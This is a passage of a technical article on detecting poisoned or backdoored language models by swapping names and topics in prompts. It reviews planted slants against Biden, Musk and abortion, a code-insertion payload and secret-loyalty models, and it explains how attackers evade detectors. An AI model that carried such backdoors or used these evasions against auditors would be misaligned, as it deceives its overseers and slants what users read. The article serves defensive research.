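Swapping names is older than the poisoning attacks it might detect. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, used it on classifiers that nobody had attacked. They reasoned that a classifier could learn to associate a name with hostility simply because the name often appears in hostile text. Their toxicity classifier scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 out of 1 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. But their sentiment classifier, on a scale from −1 to +1, rated the Rihanna sentence as more negative, at −0.60 compared with −0.30.

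For a proper test, the researchers took real online comments that contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she" and replaced the pronoun with each name on a list. Choosing comments by their pronouns avoided filling the test with the kinds of things people say about particular celebrities. If $f(x)$ is a classifier's score for the original comment, and $f(x_n)$ is its score with name $n$ inserted, the three main measures are

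$$\text{ScoreSens}(n)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x_n)-f(x)\big]$$

$$\text{ScoreDev}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{StdDev}_n\, f(x_n)\big]$$

$$\text{ScoreRange}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_n f(x_n)-\min_n f(x_n)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all comments. Score sensitivity is the average change in score when a given name replaces the pronoun. Score deviation is the spread of scores across names within a single comment. Score range is the difference between the highest and lowest scores across names in a comment, and it tends to grow as the list of names gets longer.

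The swap gap is the difference between two score sensitivities. The original comment's score cancels:

$$\text{ScoreSens}(e)-\text{ScoreSens}(c)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[f(x_e)-f(x_c)\big]$$

Prabhakaran and colleagues used 1,000 comments from each of four sources: politicians' Facebook pages, other public figures' Facebook pages, Reddit and the fitness forum Fitocracy. They chose names of controversial people, based on how often Wikipedia users edited the articles about them. The score range was between 0.10 and 0.12 for toxicity and between 0.36 and 0.42 for sentiment. The deviation was about 0.02 for toxicity and 0.07 to 0.08 for sentiment. The sentiment scale is twice as wide as the toxicity scale, but even with its figures halved, the sentiment classifier was more sensitive to names.

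The average effect of any one name was much smaller. In the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by just over 0.03 and others lowered it by almost 0.02, so the largest swap gap between two names was about 0.05, roughly half the range within a typical comment. The name that looks worst must change from one comment to the next, so a tester who relies on one or two prompts could easily find a difference that would disappear over a thousand prompts.

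Small changes in score can still change which comments the classifier labels toxic. The researchers compared the set of comments labelled toxic with the pronoun to the set labelled toxic with a name. Depending on the threshold for "toxic", 10% to 40% of the comments in either set were missing from the other. Names also had more effect in comments that were already less toxic. This suggests using fairly neutral templates for a swap, since a request for a company's worst failures leaves little room for a name to make the answer more negative.

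The findings also raise a problem for testers who use a classifier as the judge. If the names lead it to score identical praise of Corvane and Tellus Air differently, the swap gap will include the judge's bias. The tester can replace both names with a neutral placeholder before scoring, although other details may still identify a famous person. Scoring the reference model's answers with the same judge should also remove much of this bias from the excess gap.

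### What counts as matched

Two prompts are matched if they differ only in the name or topic and an accurate, unbiased model would give both the same score. Using the same template for both guarantees the first condition, but the second depends on facts about the names or topics. Prabhakaran and colleagues concede that a sentence comparing someone to Hitler should have a very different sentiment score from one comparing the same person to Gandhi. They argue that a test can still find real bias by averaging over many varied contexts. That is reasonable for a list of celebrities, but averaging won't help if one of the two names should score worse in most contexts.

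Word-for-word templates make pairing possible, but they restrict the tester to questions that make sense for both names. The tester can instead write separate prompts for each subject with the same mix of types, say twenty requests for a biography, twenty questions about controversies and twenty about achievements. These prompts can be more natural and specific, but the two sets may accidentally differ in difficulty or tone, and the tester loses the smaller standard error that pairing brings.

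A reference model can solve much of this problem, because each prompt is still identical across the two models. If the prompts about the suspected subject are $u_1,\dots,u_{n_e}$ and those about the control are $v_1,\dots,v_{n_c}$, the excess gap becomes

$$E=\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big[F(M(u_i))-F(R(u_i))\big]-\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\big[F(M(v_j))-F(R(v_j))\big]$$

The first average is how much more positive the tested model is than the reference model about the suspected subject. The second is the same comparison for the control, and subtracting it removes any general difference in tone between the models. A badly worded question about the suspected subject should lower both models' scores, so its effect should mostly cancel out. But the result now depends on having a good reference model.

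Swapping some names changes the correct answer. An accurate summary of Boeing's recent safety record has to include the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, while an accurate summary of Airbus's record does not. A tester could drop the template, or keep it and use the reference model to measure how large a gap the facts produce. A tester could also put all the facts in the prompt, as Al Mamun and colleagues did when they gave a hiring system the same CVs with different universities. This works best for obscure or invented names. If a real article about Boeing names Airbus instead, the model may correct the mistake, which adds a difference unrelated to poisoning.

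A template can also assume that the person held a particular office. "What did President ... achieve in the first hundred days?" works for Joe Biden and Barack Obama. If the name is that of a senator who never became president, a good model will point out the error, and a judge will probably call that answer neutral. The tester would then be comparing an assessment with a correction. The tester can avoid this by choosing a control who held the same office or by asking about a career in public life. The tester can also read some of the reference model's answers to check that it accepts the premise for both names.

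Abortion is harder to swap because it has no natural counterpart. Gun control and capital punishment are also divisive in the United States, but answers about them contain different facts and discuss death to different degrees. A judge that scores the tone of the whole text might rate even a balanced answer about executions as very negative. "Negative about abortion" is also ambiguous, since an answer could criticize the procedure, laws that permit it or people who oppose it. The tester has to choose one meaning, use several control topics in case one is unusual, and rely on separately written prompts with a reference model.

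Researchers can also compare several models on the same issue instead of using a control topic. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes a study of six models that covered 107 issues in Swedish politics and 77 writing tasks. The researchers classified about 148,000 texts as positive, negative or neutral towards the relevant proposal, then compared them with the parties' positions. Most of the models were usually near the middle, while xAI's Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The other models serve as a rough baseline for Grok, though they could share a bias.

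### Swapping the viewpoint instead of the topic

A swap can also keep the topic and reverse the opinion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced an automated test of this kind in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, covering 150 topics in American politics and nine types of task. One prompt might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' health care policy, and its partner for one in favour of the Republicans'. The topics include abortion, since it has opposing positions even though there is no counterpart to swap in.

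Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* scores each pair of answers with a grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judges whether the first is better, the second is better or the two are similarly helpful. The grader is supposed to consider qualities such as the evidence in an argument or the originality of a story. The pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above 0.5. The grader separately rates each answer for refusal and for how much it acknowledges opposing views.

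| Date of the result | Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| November 2025 | Grok 4 | 96% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| November 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 | 89% |
| November 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 95% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96% |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 94.9% |
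| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.3% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | 99% |

The April figures come from Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), and the September figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from a machine-run news site, attributes the October figure to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). A difference of a point or two between rows means little, because Anthropic has revised the test over time and only some models had a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer). The two Mythos results are a fairer comparison, because both models ran without a system prompt. Anthropic traced the improvement between them to requests for funny political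 stories and requests to persuade the user.

The models compared differently on the other measures. In the 2025 test, Anthropic found that Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Llama 4 in 31%. Llama 4 refused most often, 9% of the time, while Grok 4 hardly ever refused.

A Claude model might favor Claude when grading it, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as well. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human raters in a similar exercise. Much of that agreement could be chance, because most pairs are even-handed and two graders who nearly always chose "similarly helpful" would also agree most of the time. Anthropic also reports a Cohen's kappa of only 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. With 92% observed agreement, that kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement.

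The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. The appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, where one answer only said that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user had asked, or where one answer was clearly more persuasive. The graders applied different standards for whether two answers were similarly helpful, and I think Claude's is closer to what most people would mean by that.

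The Stochastic Parrot also ran 36 pairs of its own with two graders from outside Anthropic. The graders judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on 35 or 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34 or 35. This eases concern about the choice of grader, but with only 36 pairs the true rates could be as low as 82%.

A perfect score on the paired prompts would be weak evidence of how a model treats a named entity, because the grader compares how well the model helps each side. A glowing essay about the Democrats and an equally good glowing essay about the Republicans count as even-handed, although each is strongly slanted. A model poisoned to be hostile to one senator would pass if no prompt mentioned that senator. If an attacker made the model refuse every prompt about abortion, both answers in each abortion pair would be equally useless, and only the separate refusal score would reveal the problem.

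Averaging over so many topics also hides a narrow attack. Each topic accounts for nine of the 1,350 pairs, or about 0.7%, so a model could favour the same side in all nine and still score 99.3%. The even-handedness score also doesn't show which side got the better answer in a failed pair. A tester who suspects a particular topic should look at that topic's pairs alone and record which side the model favours.

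### Choosing the score

A swap can reveal a payload only if the score $F$ responds to that payload. For an attack like the one on Biden, the obvious choice is sentiment towards the entity, which isn't affected by grim facts about the subject unless the answer blames the entity for them. The sentiment of the whole text is also worth scoring in case the attack is model spinning, but it changes with any difference in subject matter.

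Both measures can miss a slant that lies in the choice of facts. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes an audit in which 160 Americans asked ChatGPT about the midterm elections with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. Two AI judges rated which party each answer favoured, and with memory on, answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised.

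If the tester has no idea what the payload is, a distance between text embeddings is more general. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $v(a)$ and $v(b)$ are the lists for two answers, a common measure of distance is

$$D(a,b)=1-\frac{v(a)\cdot v(b)}{\lVert v(a)\rVert\,\lVert v(b)\rVert}$$

This distance could pick up an inserted line of code or a sudden change of subject as well as a hostile tone. But it has no direction, and it doesn't average out to zero when the name makes no difference, because two answers to the same prompt also differ. The tester should therefore ask about the same entity twice and subtract the distance between those two answers from the distance between the swapped answers. The Algorithms+Elections Project used the same kind of baseline for slant and found that an answer with memory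 and one without differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did. The tester should also remove the names from the text before measuring, or the distance will partly reflect the difference between the names Corvane and Tellus Air.

Refusals are easier to score. If $F$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, the swap gap is the difference between two refusal rates. Its absolute value is the demographic parity difference that Al Mamun and colleagues used. The Stochastic Parrot found such a gap when it swapped party names in a request for an email involving a neighbour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version 7 times out of 10 and the Democratic version once. Because the test repeated one template ten times, it is decent evidence about that email but weak evidence about how the model treats the two parties. Testers also have to decide what counts as a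 refusal. Anthropic counts an answer with warnings or apologies as compliance if it still does the task, so detecting a payload that only added warnings to answers about one company would require a different score.

Correctness is the natural score for false labels and false claims. In one example from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard test of stereotypes, two people aged 78 and 22 attend a book club, and the model has to identify the forgetful one. The right answer is "unknown" unless the text says which one it is. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was right 100% of the time when the text didn't give the answer and 89.9% of the time when it did. The benchmark also measures whether errors lean towards stereotypes, and Mythos 5.1's errors hardly did.

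Measuring correctness also works when swapping the name changes the right answer. The answer to "When did ... first win an election?" differs for each politician, but the tester can still compare how often the model gets it right. A clean model may also have an accuracy gap between names, because models are more accurate about famous people, and the tester can measure that gap on the reference model.

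Scoring the same answers in several ways takes little extra work once the model has written them. But each extra score makes it more likely that a large gap will appear by chance, so the tester should choose the main score before looking at any results.

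## Tests in which changing the name exposed the poison

When one name is both the trigger and the target, swapping it for another name measures the difference the attacker is trying to create. Someone who wants a model to turn readers against Joe Biden needs its answers about Biden to become more negative while its answers about other people stay the same. A more effective attack therefore widens the gap between the model's answers about Biden and its answers about any other politician.

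The argument that a swap will expose such an attack has four premises:

1. The attack changes answers about the target by enough to matter.
2. It leaves answers about comparable names almost unchanged.
3. Ordinary questions about the target set it off.
4. The tester's score responds to the payload.

If all four conditions hold, the excess gap is about as large as the attack's effect. Attackers have good reasons to make the attack strong and selective, and it has to work on ordinary questions because they can't control what users type. The tester is responsible for choosing a suitable score.

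The people who build these attacks already use similar tests to measure them. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov gave their spun models each article with and without the trigger. Yan and colleagues asked their poisoned models about other people and topics as well as the target. Graf and colleagues took sentences that favour one company over a rival, swapped the two names, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions.

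Swapping the name can only reveal what remains of the attack. At the highest poisoning rate, the largest model that Graf and colleagues pretrained on poisoned text preferred the attacker's company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model of the same size. After both models had clean instruction tuning, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%. A tester would probably have caught the poisoned model before this tuning and cleared it afterwards, when it had almost stopped favouring the attacker's company.

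### What it costs to hide the slant

An attacker could try to close the gap by keeping answers about the target close to normal ones, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that this also weakens the attack. In one version of their summariser, the summaries of articles with the trigger matched the human-written ones as well as a clean model's did. But 40.8% of them were positive, against 40.9% without the trigger, so there was no slant to detect. In their main experiments, the difference was 25 points.

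They had in mind a detector that compares whole texts. An attacker might do a little better against that kind, because changing one adjective can make a summary positive while barely changing its overall meaning. Scoring sentiment directly leaves less room for this, because a slant that doesn't affect a good sentiment score is slight.

The attacker might settle for a weak slant and rely on reaching many users. The more questions a tester asks, the weaker the slant must be to escape detection. Suppose a tester asks both the tested model and a reference model 200 questions about each of two names, and about 10% of the answers are negative in each case. The standard error of the excess gap (the tested model's gap between the names minus the reference model's) is then about 4 points, so a slant of less than about 8 points could pass for noise. With 2,000 questions about each name, the limit is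 below 3 points.

Some attacks are unintentionally weak. For instance, the smallest of Yan and colleagues' LoRA models was 3.5 points more negative about abortion than a clean model, a difference of about one standard error with 200 questions. Swapping the name would not have revealed this attack, but most users would not have noticed it either.

The attacker gives up much less by keeping answers normal on *other* subjects. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with a penalty for changing their behaviour on prompts without the trigger. In these models, excluding one that the training ruined, a payload of general negativity still appeared in about 68% of answers with the trigger and 3% without it. The triggers were inserted words and phrases, not the subject of the question. But the result suggests that this kind of concealment doesn't shrink the difference in answers when the name is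 swapped, and if anything makes the control more reliable, even though it may defeat tests that look for changes on ordinary prompts.

### A detector that tries forty names

In 2022 Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov presented a detector for spun models that requires neither a reference model nor knowledge of the payload. The tester lists names that an attacker might have chosen and inserts each one into a set of test articles. The model summarises every article with and without the name. A second model turns the summaries into embeddings, and the detector measures the distance between each pair. For each name, the average distance across all the articles, $x_c$, measures how much the name changes the output.

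Any name changes a summary somewhat, so the detector looks for names that change it unusually much. It computes an anomaly index,

$$A_c=\frac{x_c-m}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

where $m$ is the median of the numbers for all the names. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of those numbers from $m$. Unlike an ordinary standard deviation, it hardly changes if one name has an enormous effect, so the poisoned name can't hide by inflating the measure of what is normal. The factor 1.4826 puts the result on the same scale as a standard deviation when the numbers follow a bell curve. The detector flags any name with an index above 2.24.

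Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested name swapping with a list of 40 large American companies on three summarisers, which had different meta-tasks but the same trigger, "Twitter". The detector picked out "Twitter", but "Facebook" also had a high anomaly index. The researchers think the model treated the two companies alike because their names have similar meanings.

A tester who suspected only that someone had tampered with answers about Twitter could easily have picked Facebook as the control. Some of the poison's effect would then have appeared in both sets of answers and cancelled out. Using forty names for comparison reduces this risk, because one contaminated name has little influence on the median.

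The threshold of 2.24 reflects how often ordinary names cross it, not how likely a flagged name is to be an outlier, which the researchers put at 97.5%. If the values for ordinary names follow a bell curve, about 1.25% of them will be above 2.24 by chance. With 40 names, a clean model would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a name just over the threshold needs a second test, preferably with a reference model.

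The method also takes a lot of computation because it runs the whole test set again for every name. Testing 40 names on the 11,332 test articles in XSum would require about 450,000 summaries. The computation grows in proportion to the number of names, and the detector can't find a name that isn't on the list.

### Biden compared with Harris and Trump

The best worked example of a swap is in an appendix to the virtual prompt injection paper. Yan and colleagues chose nine contrast topics for each topic they had attacked and had ChatGPT write 200 questions about each. They put these questions to the poisoned Alpaca model and a clean one, then used ChatGPT to judge whether each answer was negative about its topic. The questions about different people match in type but not word for word.

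For the model poisoned to be negative about Joe Biden, the shares of negative answers about three politicians were as follows.

| Subject | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% | 44.5% |
| Kamala Harris | 0% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% |

The score is the percentage of negative answers, so a positive gap means the model is more negative about Biden than about the control. With Harris as the control, the swap gap is 43.0 points for the poisoned model and zero for the clean one.

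With Trump as the control, the poisoned model's gap is only $44.5-36.0=8.5$ points. The standard error for two separate sets of 200 questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.445\times0.555}{200}+\frac{0.36\times0.64}{200}}\approx0.049$$

or 4.9 points. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, which falls short of the usual standard of two. The clean model's gap is $0-35.5=-35.5$ points. Someone who ran this swap on both models, without knowing which was which, would probably accuse the clean one of bias and find the poisoned one nearly even-handed.

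Subtracting the clean model's gap corrects the mistake:

$$E=8.5-(-35.5)=44.0$$

This excess gap is more than seven times its standard error of about 5.9 points and almost the same as the 43.0 points obtained with Harris. The poison made the model about as negative towards Biden as it already was towards Trump, so comparing the two men within the poisoned model did not reveal the change.

It isn't clear why clean Alpaca was so much more negative about Trump. The cause could be its training text, or ChatGPT may have written more questions about Trump that invite criticism. The cause doesn't affect the excess gap, because both models received the same questions about him.

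### Abortion and the choice of control

The result for abortion was similar. The poisoned model was negative in 32.0% of its answers about abortion and 30.5% of those about capital punishment, a gap of 1.5 points, or about a third of a standard error. The clean model's figures were 10.0% and 33.0%, a gap of −23.0 points. The excess gap, which is the poisoned model's gap minus the clean model's, is therefore 24.5 points, or about four standard errors.

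Censorship is an even worse control if the tester has no reference model. The poisoned model was negative in 54.6% of its answers about censorship, so it looks biased in favour of abortion by 22.6 points when the two topics are compared. It looks biased against abortion by 27.3 points when the comparison topic is gun control.

Repeating the calculation with all nine controls for each attacked topic gives these ranges, in percentage points:

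| Attacked topic | Poisoned model's swap gap | Excess gap |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 8.5 to 44.5 | 43.0 to 45.4 |
| OpenAI | 56.6 to 71.0 | 60.7 to 66.0 |
| Abortion | −22.6 to 32.0 | 19.1 to 24.5 |

Changing the control topic shifted the raw gap for abortion by more than 50 points but the excess gap by only about five. With a good reference model, the choice among the nine topics hardly mattered.

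Without a clean model for comparison, a tester could measure the gap between the suspected target and each of several controls, then take the median. This works quite well for abortion, where the median gap is 23.9 points in the poisoned model and 2.7 in the clean one. But it would falsely suggest that clean Alpaca had been poisoned against Trump. The model was negative in no more than 2% of its answers about any of the other eight people whom Yan and colleagues compared with Biden, so the median gap for Trump would be around 35 points.

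The poison spread a little to similar subjects. Yan and colleagues ranked the contrast topics by how close their embeddings were to the attacked topic's. In all three cases, the closest topic showed the largest increase in negative answers: 1.5 points for Harris, 5.3 for DeepMind when the attack was on OpenAI, and 2.9 for euthanasia when it was on abortion. Each increase could be noise, but if similarity made no difference, the chance of the closest of nine topics ranking first all three times would be 1 in 729.

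This spread slightly reduces the excess gap, as it could have when "Facebook" was the control for "Twitter". An attacker could prevent the spread by adding ordinary training examples about the similar topic, as Yan and colleagues point out, but those examples would only make that topic a better control.

The same comparison works for payloads other than tone. In the coding attack, the "name" is a programming language. The poisoned model inserted the attacker's line of code into 39.6% of its answers to Python problems and 3.0% of its answers to Java problems. Clean Alpaca never inserted it in Python. A simple text search can count the insertions.

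### How good the reference model has to be

Yan and colleagues had an almost ideal reference model in clean Alpaca, which had the same starting weights and training procedure as the poisoned model, and 99% of the same data. They also trained a control model on ordinary answers to the questions used in the poisoned data. Its share of negative answers was within 0.5 points of clean Alpaca's for Biden, 2 for OpenAI and 1.5 for abortion. Harmless training on the same subject therefore moved that share by at most 2 points, while the poison moved it by 22 to 66.

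A tester is more likely to have only the base model, from before any fine-tuning. The comparison then also includes everything the harmless part of the fine-tuning changed. *Localize-and-Detect* shows how large those changes can be. It looks for poison by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model on a list of candidate tasks, which it ranks by how much the two models' next-token predictions differ. In tests on virtual prompt injection, the method identified the attackers' trigger scenarios.

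But among 108 models with poison tied to a task, such as writing verse, the poisoned task ranked first for change in only 12. In the other 96, one of two unpoisoned tasks had changed more. One of these was part of the harmless training data, and the other was absent from the training data but also ranked near the top in clean fine-tuned models.

A swap is less exposed to this problem because ordinary fine-tuning distorts the excess gap only if it affects the two names differently. That could well happen if, for example, the developer added recent news about only one of the companies. The best reference is therefore a model with the same ordinary fine-tuning but without the suspect data. A tester who lacks one should treat a small excess gap with caution.

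### Models poisoned against Elon Musk

Alpaca is an old and weak model, so the same kind of attack might not leave such a clear difference in newer ones. For ToxScreen, released in July 2026, Hughes and colleagues planted their Musk attack in six newer models and tested each on 60 prompts that name Musk and 100 that don't. The table gives the share of answers that counted as successful attacks, using the strongest version for each model.

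| Model | Musk in the prompt | Musk not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 63% | 0% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 92% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97% | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 100% | 0% |

The attack worked on all six models. A related attack, which used an inserted trigger to make the model negative about everything, reached only 5% on OLMo and 8% on the largest Llama. Model size doesn't explain the results of either attack.

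These results make it likely that swapping the name would expose the Musk models, but they don't test a swap directly. The judge scored only negativity towards Musk, and answers to prompts that don't mention him will rarely discuss him, so the right-hand column would be close to zero even if the model had become hostile to everybody. A proper swap would put, say, Jeff Bezos in the same questions and score sentiment towards Bezos. The training data included neutral answers about other subjects, which gives some reason to expect a normal result. Hughes and colleagues also trained a clean counterpart for each poisoned configuration, so a tester could calculate the excess gap.

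### Searching for an unknown trigger

ToxScreen mainly studies a harder problem than the one a name swap solves, because the defender knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for but not what triggers it, and has no training data or trusted reference model. Hughes and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that a defender has such a model. Someone auditing a company's only release often doesn't, but the Trump comparison shows how badly a swap can go wrong without one.

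The most successful method was a brute-force search. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack and in the top three in 17. Three methods that use a model's gradients to construct a trigger never found the planted one.

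The successes were easiest to interpret when the trigger scored far above the other candidates. On Qwen3, 97% of random candidates also made a poisoned safety classifier label harmful prompts as safe, so ranking first was uninformative. In another attack on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th. Poisoning had made some models so easy to push into bad behaviour that many strings had the same effect as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues note that this vulnerability is also a sign that something is wrong with a model.

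None of this is good evidence that ranking strings would find Elon Musk's name. The counts combine all the attacks, and the researchers describe the Musk attack as invisible to a search over tokens. Putting "Musk" before a request for a pasta recipe doesn't turn it into a question about him, so a judge of sentiment towards Musk has nothing to score. A swap avoids this problem because the tester writes questions in which the name is the subject.

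In the companion post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues expect the search to fail on any trigger that isn't one or a few tokens. They also argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. A model contains countless behaviours that resemble backdoors, they write, such as answering in Spanish after the words "Respond Spanish:", and most are harmless. A defender who looks for every conditional behaviour will therefore get endless false alarms. The spinning detector is a partial exception. It compares names with one another and flags a name that changes a summary far more than 39 similar names do, whatever the change is, so the defender doesn't need to know the attacker's aim.

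The search showed that Llama 3.1, trained to comply with harmful requests that contained a phrase about Biden, also complied in up to 97% of cases when the phrase was "Donald Trump" or "Barack Obama". It had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general. Swapping Biden for Obama would have produced almost no gap, and comparing that gap with a reference model's wouldn't have helped, because the poison had changed the answers for both names. The tester would have needed a less similar control, such as an athlete, or could have compared each politician's results with the reference model separately.

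The poison spread much further here than in Yan and colleagues' experiments, where negative answers about Trump rose by only half a point. One likely reason is that the phrases in this attack were unrelated to the requests, so training did less to teach the model exactly who they referred to. Testers can't know in advance how far an attack has spread, so it makes sense to use at least one close control and one distant one.

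Hughes and colleagues also found a side effect that a tester could check for without suspecting any name. The poisoned models scored close to their clean counterparts on three of four standard benchmarks, but their accuracy differed by as much as 10 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The attacks on sentiment, including the one on Musk, raised the TruthfulQA score, while the attacks that suppressed refusals lowered it. The tester again needs a clean counterpart to notice the change, and the change doesn't show whom the attacker targeted.

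### When the tester also has to know a condition

Swapping in the right name can still fail to expose the poison if ordinary questions don't trigger the attack. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage harmful acts that would benefit one politician, whom the paper doesn't name. The models were meant to do this only when the conversation also met a hidden condition.

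The researchers then audited one of these models, knowing both the favoured politician's name and the condition, and repeated the audit with four other politicians' names. The behaviour appeared in 18% of answers for the favoured politician and between 4% and 8% for the others. A separate audit, in which an AI agent held the conversations, also set the favoured politician apart on three of four measures.

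When the agent knew the name but not the condition, swapping in the other politicians produced no meaningful difference. Lamerton and Roger attribute this to how rarely the model showed the behaviour in those conversations. The attack was still highly specific to one person, since the behaviour appeared at most once in 100 conversations that met the condition but involved another politician. The agent was swapping the right name, but its questions weren't ones that would trigger the behaviour.

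## Attacks that a swap misses, and what would catch them

A name swap catches an attack only if the tester guesses the right name, puts it in the prompt and asks questions that set off the attack. The answers about the control also have to stay normal, the payload has to make a large enough difference, and the score has to register that difference. Researchers have built attacks that break each of these requirements, sometimes unintentionally.

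### Names the tester never tries

The Musk models of Hughes and colleagues answer normally about everyone except Musk, so someone who swapped the names of twenty other people would conclude that nothing was wrong. The obvious remedy is a longer list of names, but the cost grows quickly. In their search over tokens, Hughes and colleagues put about 24,000 candidates into about 150 prompts each:

$$24{,}000\times150=3{,}600{,}000\text{ answers}$$

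A reference model doubles that, and a judge has to read every answer. Hughes and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to measure how well the Musk attack worked, but it would have been too expensive for the search, so they switched to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much weaker judge.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. The threshold in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's spinning detector wrongly flags about 1.25% of ordinary names, which is on average half a name on a list of 40 and 300 names on a list of 24,000. To keep the chance of any false alarm at 5% on the longer list, the tester would have to ignore gaps smaller than about 4.7 standard errors, instead of the usual two. Detecting the same slant would then take about four times as many prompts per name.

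If the attack is strong, a two-stage search can find it with far fewer questions. Suppose the tester asks ten questions about each of 24,000 names and keeps any name that gets at least two negative answers. If an attack makes 44.5% of answers negative, like the one on Joe Biden by Yan and colleagues, this stage would keep the targeted name 97% of the time. It would keep a name with a normal rate of 1.5% about 1% of the time, which leaves around 225 names that weren't attacked. Asking 150 questions about each of those brings the total to roughly 275,000 answers, a thirteenth of the full search. But if an attack makes only 10% of answers negative, the first stage would keep its target only about a quarter of the time. The first stage would also keep names that get many negative answers from a clean model, so the second stage needs a reference model for comparison.

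A tester who has the model's weights may not need a list at all. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compare a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. They take the matrices through which each layer adds to the hidden state, subtract the base model's version, and split the difference into simple parts:

$$\Delta W=W^{\text{suspect}}-W^{\text{base}}=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

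Each $v_i$ is a pattern of activity inside the layer, $u_i$ is what the fine-tuned model newly adds to the hidden state when that pattern occurs, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the change. The researchers keep the four strongest parts of each matrix and translate each $u_i$ into the words it makes more likely. The best version of this translation estimates how the later layers would transform $u_i$ before it reaches the output.

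Researchers planted five backdoors in a model with 4 billion parameters. One made the model negative about Elon Musk, and another made it bring up whales whenever a prompt concerned classical music. Stealthier variants and a second way of training one backdoor brought the total to 12 settings. In 11 of them, the best version of the detection method ranked a telltale word in its top ten. But the researchers had chosen the telltale words in advance, whereas an auditor would have to read many lists of words and work out which ones mattered.

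An attacker can also evade this method by shuffling the units within each layer, which changes the weights but not the model's behaviour. Methods that compare activations or output probabilities still work after the shuffle, but they fail when the attacker trains the model to match the base model on ordinary prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both attacks.

They also tried to find the trigger by ranking every token in the vocabulary by how closely it matches what the fine-tuned layers newly respond to. This takes one short input per token instead of 150 full answers. The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour didn't dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method therefore shows which subjects the fine-tuning covered, but not whether the answers about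 them were poisoned. A swap can test that, so the two methods should work well together, with the ranking supplying a shortlist of names to swap.

Someone without the base model can try a different approach. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a trusted public model, which can come from another family, and train it to reproduce the suspect's hidden states on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts hardly ever contain the trigger, the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one. The tester then gives both models a large, varied set of prompts and looks for the ones where they differ most:

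$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\text{copy}}(x)-h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big\rVert$$

Here $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state at layer $l$ for prompt $x$. The tester still has to include the right subject somewhere but doesn't have to suspect it.

Haselhorst and colleagues used this to look for political censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, a Chinese model. Only two of the 518 groups of prompts were relevant. The ranking scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 means that the relevant groups came first, compared with 0.16 for a random order. A second way of measuring the difference between hidden states scored only 0.30. The researchers had made sure to include prompts close to the triggers they were studying, so a tester's own collection might do worse.

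### Names that appear only in the answer

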